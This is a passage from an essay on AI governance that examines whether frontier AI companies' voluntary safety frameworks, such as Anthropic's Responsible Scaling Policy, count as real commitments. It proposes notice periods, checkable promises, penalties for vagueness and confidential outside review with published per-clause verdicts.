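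Critics also complain that a promise a company can cancel whenever it likes is not really a commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections, and the company dropped that pledge nine months later. Karnofsky replies that the change was not made on a whim, since it took about a year of hard work, but outsiders saw none of that work. Anthropic's board has to approve each change, yet the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Requiring ninety days' notice, with emergency exceptions approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would give outsiders time to object while still letting Anthropic correct its mistakes.

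Companies can also show restraint without a rule requiring it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Amodei, 2026; reported in Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The pause is evidence for trusting a company's judgment. But Anthropic can also end the pause at its own discretion, so an evaluator would need a written list of the models it covers and the conditions for ending it to check it.

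### Do fines reward vagueness?

When a law fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, a company can avoid the fines by promising less. Suppose a company makes ten precise promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, it should expect up to $500,000 in fines a year, while a company with ten vague promises should expect almost none. Fines of that size hardly matter to a frontier developer, but bad publicity and lawsuits might.

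Lawmakers could reverse the incentive to write vague commitments by penalizing them. A law could require every safety commitment in a framework to name a decision-maker, a trigger, a deadline and a record, and let officials reject frameworks that don't comply. Officials could also be lenient about small breaches that a company reports itself, such as tests that finish three days late. Companies would probably respond with some boilerplate, and officials would need enough expertise to recognize it. Even so, a bad clause is easier to challenge if it names a decision-maker and a deadline.

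### Will companies promise only what is easy to count?

A company that must make checkable promises may fill its framework with easy ones, such as publication dates and training courses, but some easily checked promises are still worth having. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or require the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. Board approval seems better because the board can refuse. The value of a spending promise depends on how it defines spending, as OpenAI's 20% compute pledge showed.

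To stop companies from avoiding the hard subjects, an assessor could require at least one checkable promise for each step between a dangerous capability and a safe outcome: testing, deciding about the threshold, building the safeguards, checking that they work, and holding the model back if they don't. A framework with thirty promises about testing and none about holding the model back would fail, even if all thirty were easy to check. The required promises would not cover everything that matters, and companies should list the rest as aspirations instead of leaving it out.

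### Can someone check in secret and report in public?

Some evidence would help attackers if a company published it. In a discussion of *Anthropic Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader suggested as a compromise that Anthropic show one of its internal policies to an outside auditor, who would publish an assessment of its quality. The nuclear industry has a similar practice, international peer review, but reveals less. According to Homewood and colleagues, the results are confidential, though a plant may disclose that a review took place.

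For AI commitments, the reviewer could publish one of four verdicts on each clause: kept, broken, not yet triggered, or impossible to tell. The reviewer would also list the kinds of evidence they had seen, and the company would have no veto. If a reviewer had concluded that OpenAI broke the rewritten halting clause, based on computing logs from 7 to 28 August, they could have told the public what it needed to know without giving hackers anything useful.

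Other verdicts are riskier to publish. If a reviewer announced that a company's safeguards no longer stopped 99% of attackers, more attackers might try. The reviewer could withhold such a verdict for 30 days while the company fixed the problem, then publish it with the date they reached it. A verdict that a company missed a deadline or kept training during a halt wouldn't help attackers, so the reviewer would have no reason to delay it.

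The public would still have to trust the reviewer. A second reviewer who was not a close colleague of the first could discourage carelessness by rechecking a few verdicts chosen at random. If reviewers found the same clause impossible to check two years in a row, the company should rewrite it or move it to the aspirations.
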